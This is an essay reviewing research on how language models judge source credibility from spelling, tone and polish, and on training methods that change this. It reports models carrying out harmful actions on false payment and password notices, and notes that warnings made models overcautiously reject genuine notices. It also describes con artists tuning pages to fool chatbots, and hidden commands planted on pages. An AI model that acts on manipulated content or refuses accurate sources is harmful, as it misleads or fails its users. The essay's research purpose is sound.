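If a source's record already reflects the quality of its writing, a model that also adjusted for style would count the same evidence twice. It might start with odds of 5 to 1 that a newspaper's claim is true, based on the paper's record, and then double them because the prose is good. Its confidence would then be 91 per cent when it should be 83. For a misspelt forum post, the same mistake would lower its confidence from 17 per cent to 6.

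Direct evidence can also make style irrelevant. If a model can read the inspector's signed report on the Harwick footbridge, it doesn't need to judge a forum user's summary by how well it's written. But a model often can't tell whether a report is genuine, so weaker clues such as style may still help.

Knowing the source rarely screens off style completely, because style can vary with accuracy within a single source. A newspaper's live blog may have more typos and more factual errors than its next-day report. Typos can also be a direct sign of error. Someone reporting a bridge closure who types "cabels" for "cables" may also have typed "3 march" for "13 march", however honest and well informed they are. The misspelling is a reason to double-check the date, but hardly a reason to doubt that the bridge closed.

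The case for using style is therefore strongest for text with no source label, which includes most pretraining data. It is much weaker for a search assistant that can see a page's web address and look up the publisher's record. But a label helps only if it is genuine, and many small websites have no record to look up.

### Why polish used to be informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers could learn something about a worker from a degree even if the worker learned nothing useful while earning it. The degree only has to be harder for less able people to get, so that they don't find it worth the trouble.

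Polished prose may once have been reliable evidence that a writer was careful. Suppose being believed is worth 10 points to any writer, and the effort of polishing prose subtracts 4 points for a careful writer and 15 for a careless one. Only the careful writer gains by doing it, so readers can treat polished prose as a sign of care. If a chatbot reduces the effort to 1 point for both, both will produce polished prose and readers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

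In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers written with a language model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts. They measured writing complexity with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

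More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no signs of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers that did, even though the latter were more complex on average. This reversal appeared on all three preprint servers in the study and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. It also appeared when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

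Spence's theory doesn't fully explain this result. If polish had simply become easy to produce, complexity should have stopped predicting quality, but here it predicted low quality. The way the researchers detected language model use may explain this. They acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's output, so the papers it detects may come disproportionately from authors who revised little. Among those papers, complex prose may show how much of the writing the author left to the model.

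Complexity is also different from polish. A good editor often shortens long sentences and replaces long words, and a badly written paper can have a high complexity score. Kusumegi and colleagues present their findings as correlations, and their data ends before reasoning models arrived, which write much better than GPT-3.5. Still, if a feature is a good sign in one group of papers and a bad sign in another, a reader can't interpret it without knowing how the author produced the text.

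This doesn't refute the argument from Bayes' rule, because a reader can lower the likelihood ratio as polish becomes easier to produce. But somebody has to keep that ratio up to date, and a developer who can't may do better to set it to 1, so that the model ignores polish. In the invented example, ignoring polish would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points before machine polish and would lower it by only 2.5 afterwards.

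### Cues that people can exploit

When a model gives weight to style, it gives people an incentive to fake that style. If a popular chatbot favoured pages written like a medical journal, sellers of false cures would have reason to write that way. The chatbot's reliance on the style would therefore make it weaker evidence of credibility. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

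Con artists have a stronger incentive to imitate credible writing when chatbots judge sources than when human readers do. People judge pages in different ways, so a page that fools one reader may not fool another. When many people rely on the same chatbot, a page that fools it can mislead all of them. A con artist can also test versions of a page on the chatbot until one works.

Wan and colleagues recognised that their results could help people build "trustworthy" websites full of misinformation. They published anyway, arguing that attackers could already exploit these weaknesses and that researchers need to know about them to fix them.

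Even if people can fake any cue, including names and references, some cues are much harder to fake than others. A chatbot can rewrite a page in seconds, while a newspaper needs years to build a good record and can lose it with a few false stories. This is a reason for models to prefer cues that are hard to fake. Some that are easy to fake may still be useful, since plenty of people who post false claims aren't trying to fool a chatbot and won't bother to disguise them.

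### Who loses credibility

Spelling depends on much more than care. People make more mistakes if they are writing in a second language, had little schooling or have dyslexia, but none of these makes them worse at noticing, for example, that a bridge has closed.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury refuses to believe his true account. Fricker also observes that a speaker's accent can affect how credible they seem, particularly when the hearer has nothing else to go on. Spelling and grammar can affect a writer's credibility in much the same way.

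For some groups, discounting claims for bad spelling would be inaccurate as well as unfair. Suppose that among people writing in a second language, 60 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones contain errors. The likelihood ratio for these writers is 1. A model that applied the general ratio of one third would give their misspelt claims a 25 per cent chance of being true, when the correct figure is 50.

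It is harder to say what a model should do if bad spelling slightly predicts error in every group. Most badly spelt claims might then deserve a little less belief, but the model would still discount many people who are right. Fricker does not count every such case as an injustice. She describes a hearer who distrusts a speaker for avoiding eye contact, when the speaker is only shy. Fricker considers this an innocent error if the hearer relied on good evidence rather than prejudice.

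That defence seems weaker for a widely used model. The shy speaker who is unlucky with one hearer can try another. But somebody with dyslexia could lose credibility for the same reason each time a model sorts their job application, reads their complaint to a landlord or summarises their report to a city council. Fricker considers testimonial injustice most serious when a prejudice affects people in many parts of their lives like this. Whether a model can be prejudiced in her sense is debatable, but the effect on the writer would be similar.

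Readers also lose out if a model ignores a badly spelt post by the only person who saw cracks in a bridge's cables, because nobody else learns about them. Even a 25 per cent chance that the bridge is unsafe would be worth an inspection. A model should therefore judge how likely a claim is separately from deciding whether to mention it.

Ignoring style would not necessarily make judgments of credibility fairer, because other cues would take its place. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as writing becomes less informative, editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Those cues favour established researchers. An unknown researcher can improve a paper's English far more easily than get a job at a famous university.

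Language models have already made good English easier to write. After researchers started using them, those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0 to 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on the preprint server, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries posted 23.7 to 46.2 per cent more. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and researchers who were about to publish more may have been more likely to adopt the tools. But one would expect this pattern if writing in English had been holding some researchers back.

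There is little sign so far that models penalise competent non-native English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested six models as reviewers and found no overall preference for native English in papers without errors. The concern is mostly about writing with visible mistakes, and how models treat such writing is largely untested.

### When tone is part of the content

A model that ignored style completely would make different mistakes, such as taking satire as fact. OpenAI (2025) gives an example of satire in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. A user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model writes that the finance ministry has reported that unemployment is down to 2.3 per cent and inflation has halved. OpenAI approves of this reply because nobody expects satire to be accurate.

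The sentence reads like ordinary news, and only the mocking tone of the surrounding text shows that the figure is a joke. If the finished article ends up on the web, a search assistant that retrieved the sentence and looked only at the factual claim would report a false unemployment rate. The chatbots that missed the jokes in the bixonimania preprints may have failed in a similar way.

Sometimes tone shows that a writer isn't asserting a claim at all, rather than how careful the writer is. Sarcasm can even reverse a claim, as when somebody writes "great news, the bridge is closed again" to complain about the closure.

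A model should be less confident in a claim hedged with a word such as "may", but it shouldn't trust the writer less for hedging. Suppose one inspector is right 95 per cent of the time when she says "certainly" and 70 per cent of the time when she says "probably". Another says "certainly" about everything and is right 60 per cent of the time. The model should have more confidence in a claim the first inspector calls probable than in one the second calls certain.

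OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. A model that follows this ranking will hedge when it has real doubts, which gives readers useful information. It would be self-defeating for OpenAI's models to judge other writers less credible for doing the same.

A useful test of whether a model should respond to a feature of style is whether changing that feature would change the writer's claim. Correcting the spelling of "cabels" would leave the claim the same, but removing "may" or the signs that an article is satire would change it. Making the wording more or less formal usually doesn't change the claim, but there are exceptions. In a clinical note, "denies chest pain" is a standard way to record that a patient reported none, while in a newspaper "denies" might suggest that somebody is lying.

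### Who should decide

Wan and colleagues found that models weigh sources differently from people, but they don't conclude that developers should simply train models to judge as people do. They point out that people disagree about which websites are credible and may not want a model "choosing" for them. A model could instead summarise both sides or ask the user what they are looking for. Either approach would give users more control but also more work.

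Sometimes a model doesn't need to choose between two pages because they only seem to disagree, like the two about different coral snakes. Another example is the question of whether artificial sweeteners are safe for people with diabetes. One page warns about erythritol and the other defends xylitol, a different sweetener, so both could be right. A model that picked the better-written page would miss that possibility.

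But a model that presents both sides still has to judge sources. A search may find fifty pages, and the model has to decide which ones to mention and in what order. Giving a hoax and a sound study equal space treats them as equally credible, which is a mistake. Most people who ask when a bridge closed want a single date. Models will weigh sources whatever developers do, so it matters how developers tell them to do it.

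*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". By contrast, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. The sentence on websites does not specify how to recognise an unreliable one. "Low-quality" could refer to the facts, the writing or both. A model that took it to mean the writing would discount the misspelt footbridge post.

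Anthropic tells Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution would make sense when judging a writer's reliability from spelling, which is usually indirect evidence.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to base factual answers on "reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several sides, the models should cover each in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. Under these instructions, evidence matters more than presentation, but a model still has to work out which sources are reliable.

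In that version, the line "a random web page should not be trusted at all" is about whether a model should obey instructions it finds on a page, such as a hidden command to add a link to its answer. The line is easy to misread as a strict rule about evidence, but a page whose instructions a model should ignore can still be correct about when a bridge closed. Anthropic has a similar rule, under which Claude treats instructions in documents and search results as information and not as commands.

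OpenAI also has a rule about style, but it covers users, not sources. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Somebody who asks for the date of the "harwick footbrige" should get the same answer as somebody who spells it correctly. The rule is meant to stop models from flattering people by agreeing with them.

The company has since revised the document several times. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). That guidance could help a model when a user asks how to treat a disease that doesn't exist, even if the papers about it look convincing.

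The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it organised the spec around five values and that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

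The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier guidance on sources is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Two anonymous pages that disagree, one polished and one full of typos, would be a difficult case.

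Both companies' principles support telling the user what the evidence is. OpenAI suggests that models mention uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the only source for the footbridge's closure date is one anonymous forum post, the chatbot can give the date and say that this post is its only source. The user then knows how weak the evidence is, and the chatbot doesn't have to judge the writer by their spelling.

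## Training and design changes that would alter how models weigh sources

A developer who wants a model to depend less on spelling and tone could add source labels to its pretraining data, fine-tune it, or change how it handles documents when it answers. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly to protect models from false or repeated information. Few of their experiments measure the effect of style, so the rest mainly show which methods might work if adapted.

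### Source labels in pretraining data

If pretraining documents came with the names of their sources, a model would have less need to infer their reliability from style. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, at its start for the first 90 per cent of training. They left the domains out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50 per cent more text.

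This is a gain in efficiency, and the researchers did not test which of two contradictory sources the model would believe. The closest evidence is the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. That score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but the ordinary model trained on more text scored 37.8, so most of the improvement may just reflect faster learning.

The method worked equally well when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a meaningless string, so the model evidently needed only a signal of which documents came from the same place. It would need the same signal to learn a source's track record, as models did with random tags in the implicit meta-learning experiments. However, Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the method's success and cannot yet choose between them. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may just organise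 its training data better without learning anything about quality.

A more direct approach would be to tell the model how good each document is. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested giving models each document's web address, educational quality score or topic label, and only the addresses sped up pretraining. Again, this measured how fast the model learned. Quality scores might not speed up learning but could still lead a model to give more weight to high-scoring documents when they contradict low-scoring ones.

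Labels may also have a drawback. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones, because the models became worse at inferring a text's hidden features from limited context. A model trained with labels might be less likely to guess from two misspelt words that a text comes from a forum, but it might also be worse at recognising satire.

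*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) labels each pretraining document with an identifier, then trains the model to give the identifier of the document behind its answer. It tests whether the model can do this for documents that the later training did not cover. A user could then check where a claim came from, but the model may still have given that source too much weight.

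None of this work seems to test credibility. One could take Li and colleagues' contradictory biographies, label the novel-style versions with the domain of a site with a good record and the newspaper-style versions with the domain of a site with a poor record, and see which facts the model learned. Fine-tuning has already reversed the preference for newspaper prose when more of the other texts supported the novel-style versions, so the domain of a site with a good record might do the same.

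### Fine-tuning on matched inputs

Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating a table could outweigh a more credible source, also tried to train this weakness away. They used two copies of Gemma 3 4B. The first, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw two contradictory tables, each from a different source. The second, the student, saw the same tables both with and without one of them repeated. Training adjusted the student to reduce this quantity:

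> loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the teacher gives 3 March a probability of 60 per cent when the Harwick Gazette supports it and a forum user supports 5 May. If the student sees the forum user's table twice and drops to 30 per cent, the second term is large, and training pushes the student back towards 60 per cent. The first term stops the student from changing its answers when nothing is repeated.

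The training data covered newspapers and named individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. It also used different invented subjects. The student's prompt told it to consider the sources' credibility, so the results reflect the prompt as well as the training:

| Comparison | Shift caused by repetition, before → after (points) | Preference for government without repetition, before → after (points) |
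|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government and social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference. In the second, the model's preference for government sources became stronger, so the method doesn't leave preferences exactly as they were. Schuster and colleagues tested the method on one small model and on plain tables, where deleting the duplicates would have worked too. On the web, copies are often reworded, which makes them harder to find.

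Because the student imitates the teacher, this training would also preserve any preference the teacher has for formal prose. To reduce that preference in the student, the teacher could receive two tidy passages while the student receives the same passages with spelling mistakes added to one. The same loss would penalise the student whenever the mistakes changed its answer. No published study appears to have done this. The altered passages would need careful checking for changes in meaning, since a model trained on pairs in which "may" had become "does" would learn to ignore real doubt.

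The closest published experiment changes source labels instead of writing style. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied fact-checking models that receive evidence marked as coming from high-trust or low-trust sources. They propose that the evidence should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. To test this, they swapped the high and low labels without changing the text. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but on the main dataset the swap also changed 7.6 to 20.3 per cent of confident verdicts, depending on the model.

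One remedy was to train the model on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and to reward it for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.9 to 7.8 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters. For one with 8 billion, the drop from 15.0 to 14.7 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller model improved because it switched to or from "not enough information" less often, but it switched between "supports" and "refutes" as often as before.

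Ordinary training on fact-checking had made the larger model more sensitive to source labels. Before that training, swapping the label changed 10.5 per cent of its verdicts. The reward did not take labels into account, but the correct verdict for every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be "refutes", so the model may have learned to use the label as a clue. Rewarding correct answers could teach a model to rely on spelling in the same way, if the badly spelt texts in its training data were usually wrong.

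It is debatable whether the verdict should ignore the label altogether. If two pages give different closure dates and nothing else distinguishes them, a label is a good reason to choose one over the other. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible.

### Training models to use credibility ratings

Credibility-aware generation gives the model a credibility rating for each document and trains it to act on those ratings. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built about 15,000 training examples in which each document or sentence was rated high, medium or low for credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and had it write an explanation that referred to the ratings. They then fine-tuned small models to produce these explanations.

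One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, and between half and three quarters of the articles were fake. Mistral-7B answered 20.4 per cent correctly without ratings and 31.5 per cent with them. After the training, a model based on Mistral-7B reached 61.3 per cent. Some models did worse when they received ratings without training in how to use them. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 43.0 to 27.9 per cent.

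The ratings in the training data measured only how well a text matched the question, so the models learned to follow a rating, whatever it was based on. In the tests, the rating could also reflect a document's age and source:

> rating = min(relevance − penalty for age, reliability of source)

If high counts as 3 and low as 1, a highly relevant and recent article from an unreliable source gets min(3, 1), or 1. For the news questions, Pan and colleagues labeled the real articles as coming from reliable sources and those invented by language models as coming from unreliable ones. The model therefore received labels that identified the fake articles almost perfectly. The result shows that the model could use such labels, but a search assistant would first have to obtain them.

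### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a method called *CrAM* (credibility-aware attention modification) to reduce a model's attention weights for words in documents with low credibility scores, without fine-tuning the model. Attention weights control how much the processing of one word draws on another, and the model calculates them separately in many components called attention heads.

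They first look for the heads that matter. For each of 100 sample questions, they give the model several documents, one of them false, and record the probability of the false answer. They then block one head's attention to the false document and measure how far that probability falls. The heads with the largest average drops are the ones they adjust later. In those heads, they multiply the attention to each document by a rescaled score:

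> multiplier = (document's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The table shows how often Llama 2 13B gave the exact answer on two sets of questions. Except in the first row, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one false document.

| Method | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No false document | 28.9 | 62.5 |
| No defence | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5's scores stated in the prompt | 11.2 | 20.5 |
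| Documents with low GPT-3.5 scores removed | 23.7 | 54.4 |
| CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores | 25.1 | 56.2 |
| CrAM with perfect scores | 33.6 | 59.9 |

CrAM helps, but with realistic credibility scores it did less than two points better than removing the suspicious documents. On Natural Questions, CrAM with perfect scores did better than the model did with no false documents. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because some of the false documents named the correct answer in order to deny it.

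The formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a multiplier of zero, even if that document is good and scores only slightly below the others. If the Gazette's report on the footbridge scores 8 and an accurate but misspelt forum post scores 7, the adjusted heads give the post no weight. A small stylistic bias in the scores could therefore have a large effect on the answer.

The test also can't show what GPT-3.5 based its scores on. The true documents came from Wikipedia, and the false ones were news-style articles written by GPT-3.5. A scorer that preferred encyclopedia prose to news prose would have done well without checking any facts. Deng and colleagues could rule this out by having a model rewrite every document in both styles.

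### Rebuilding the evidence before judging

Peng and colleagues, who built MisBench, found that models judge a false passage better when they can compare it with a true one. In their method, Reconstruct to Discriminate, the model identifies the main subject of a passage, retrieves a description of that subject from Wikipedia and uses it to write its own account for comparison. The model then decides whether the original passage or its own account is more likely to be misinformation.

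On false passages about single facts, Llama 3 8B's detection rate rose from 18.2 to 70.7 per cent. The Wikipedia description alone raised it to only 23.2 per cent. Stronger models gained less and sometimes did worse. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 71.8 to 68.4 per cent on false passages that combined several facts.

These rates count only the false passages that a model caught. A model that called every original passage misinformation would score 100 per cent, so the test also needs true passages. Style could cause false alarms, because the model's own account will be fluent and tidy, and an accurate forum post might look less reliable on style alone. The method also needs a Wikipedia article that covers the disputed fact, so it is least useful for subjects like a footbridge closure, where other evidence is scarce.

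### Judges that check their own bias

Some of the most direct evidence on style comes from work on models that grade other models' answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made wrong answers more impressive and correct ones less so in three ways, with 500 pairs of answers for each. The wrong answer had invented citations in the first set, sounded certain while the correct answer sounded hesitant in the second, and had professional formatting in the third.

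One study compared standard instructions with two remedies that require no training. The first warned the model about the specific bias before it judged. The second, self-critique, had the model check its first judgment for signs of the bias and then decide again.

| Judge | Advantage of the wrong answer | Standard (%) | Warning (%) | Self-critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
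| | Confidence | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| | Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Citations | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| | Confidence | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| | Formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| | Confidence | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| | Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

*Share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.*

Confidence and formatting rarely misled these judges, even under standard instructions. Invented citations, which look like evidence, misled them much more often. On pairs with invented citations, self-critique corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. When self-critique failed, Claude had usually identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called its judgment unbiased.

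The warnings worked, whereas telling models not to favour a news source had little effect. This may be because Yin and colleagues used factual questions with clear answers. A strong model may already know the answers, so a warning can prompt it to rely on that knowledge. Model reviewers that favoured confident versions of research papers had no known answer to rely on, and a model judging an anonymous page on an obscure subject would be in much the same position.

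In every pair, the citations, confidence or formatting favoured the wrong answer. A judge that always rejected the answer with a citation would therefore have scored perfectly on the first set. To show that a warning makes judges ignore these features rather than penalise them, Yin and colleagues would also need pairs in which the features favour the correct answer.

### Where credibility scores come from

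Credibility-aware generation and CrAM depend on scores from elsewhere. In their best results, the researchers assigned the scores themselves, knowing which documents were false.

Professional ratings are one practical source of credibility labels. Su and colleagues took most of their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets, and from a manual list of about 150 websites. But these ratings cover publishers, not individual claims, and an anonymous post or a small company's website usually has none.

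A language model can rate the credibility of any page, but it may use style to do so. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had three models rate 2,302 news websites from the text of their homepages. The models agreed with the rating service NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it considers unreliable. They did less well on reliable sites, a third of which GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled unreliable. When the models listed keywords to explain their ratings, "neutral tone" and "neutral language" were common for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" was common for unreliable ones.

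These keywords may not reveal what drove the ratings, since models' explanations often differ from their behaviour. The models could also have recognised well-known outlets. But if tone did affect the ratings, a system that used them would reintroduce the stylistic bias through its credibility ratings. The bias would then be harder to notice, because the answering model would receive only a number.

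A third option is to score sources by how often they turn out to be right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate this without human fact-checkers. Their system puts the same factual questions to each source, using only that source's documents, and takes a vote. It then checks how often each source agreed with the winning answer, adjusts the sources' votes and repeats the process. With N sources, a source's weight is

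> weight = N × (share of its answers that agreed with the vote) − 1

Suppose the council, the Gazette and a forum user have each answered ten questions about past road closures, and agreed with the vote on nine, eight and three of them. Their weights are 1.7, 1.4 and −0.1, so in the next round the forum user's vote counts slightly against the answer they give. The formula does not include spelling, so a forum user who was usually right would earn a high weight, however badly they wrote.

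The researchers tried the method on two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. They estimated that 17.5, 53.9 and 66.0 per cent of the claims were true, compared with actual shares of 16.5, 60.6 and 73.8 per cent. Judgments of individual claims were less accurate for the X account, because fewer other sources had covered its recent posts. Hwang and colleagues warn that specialised topics have the same problem.

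Voting also relies on sources making their mistakes independently. If several websites copy the same error, they can outvote an accurate one and raise each other's weights. Style could also influence how a model interprets the pages it retrieves. Still, of the three options, voting depends least on how a source writes. It can't help with an anonymous page that has no track record, which is where relying on style is most tempting.

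### Ignoring style or weighing it correctly

A model that ignores style gives the same answer whether a passage is tidy or misspelt. To test this, researchers would change only the style, confirm that the model still understands the passage, and count how many answers change beyond the usual variation between runs, ideally finding none.

A model that weighs style correctly may change its answer when the style changes, as long as its confidence matches how often such claims are true. To test this, researchers would collect real claims they can check and ask the model how likely each one is to be true. If 67 per cent of the well-written anonymous claims are true, the model should give them an average probability of about 67 per cent. The claims should keep their original wording, because rewriting them would remove the natural link between style and accuracy that the test is meant to measure.

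One way to score the answers is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. With the earlier invented figures for the spread of machine polish, three models that see nothing except style would score as follows:

| Model | Before machine polish | After machine polish |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores style and always says 50 per cent | 0.250 | 0.250 |
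| Uses the old link between style and truth | 0.208 | 0.270 |
| Keeps the link up to date | 0.208 | 0.248 |

Once chatbots polish sources' writing, a model that still weighs style as it did before judges credibility worse than one that ignores style, and even a model that has perfectly adjusted how it weighs style gains almost nothing from it. These numbers are a reason to train models to ignore spelling and polish, at least where chatbots write much of the text.

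The two aims also need different training data. Pairs of texts that differ only in style and have the same correct answer teach a model to ignore style. Real documents with checked claims teach it how style and truth are related in that collection, and developers would have to replace the documents as the relationship changed.

General tests of source judgment don't show whether a model recognises bad sources by name, style or content. *The SMeL Test*, for example, checks whether a model declines to answer from a single untrustworthy source, follows the better of two contradictory sources, and leaves unreliable material out of a summary. A good score would show only that the model discounts bad sources.

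Better ratings may not lead to better decisions either. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, and genuine ones from the same invented organisations. The models rated each notice and were then asked to act on it. Even when they had rated a false notice untrustworthy, they carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

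A warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models tested, but it could also make them reject genuine notices. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 per cent, while correct responses to genuine notices fell from 89 to 48 per cent. A method meant to stop models from accepting polished falsehoods could similarly make them reject all sources, including accurate posts with spelling mistakes.
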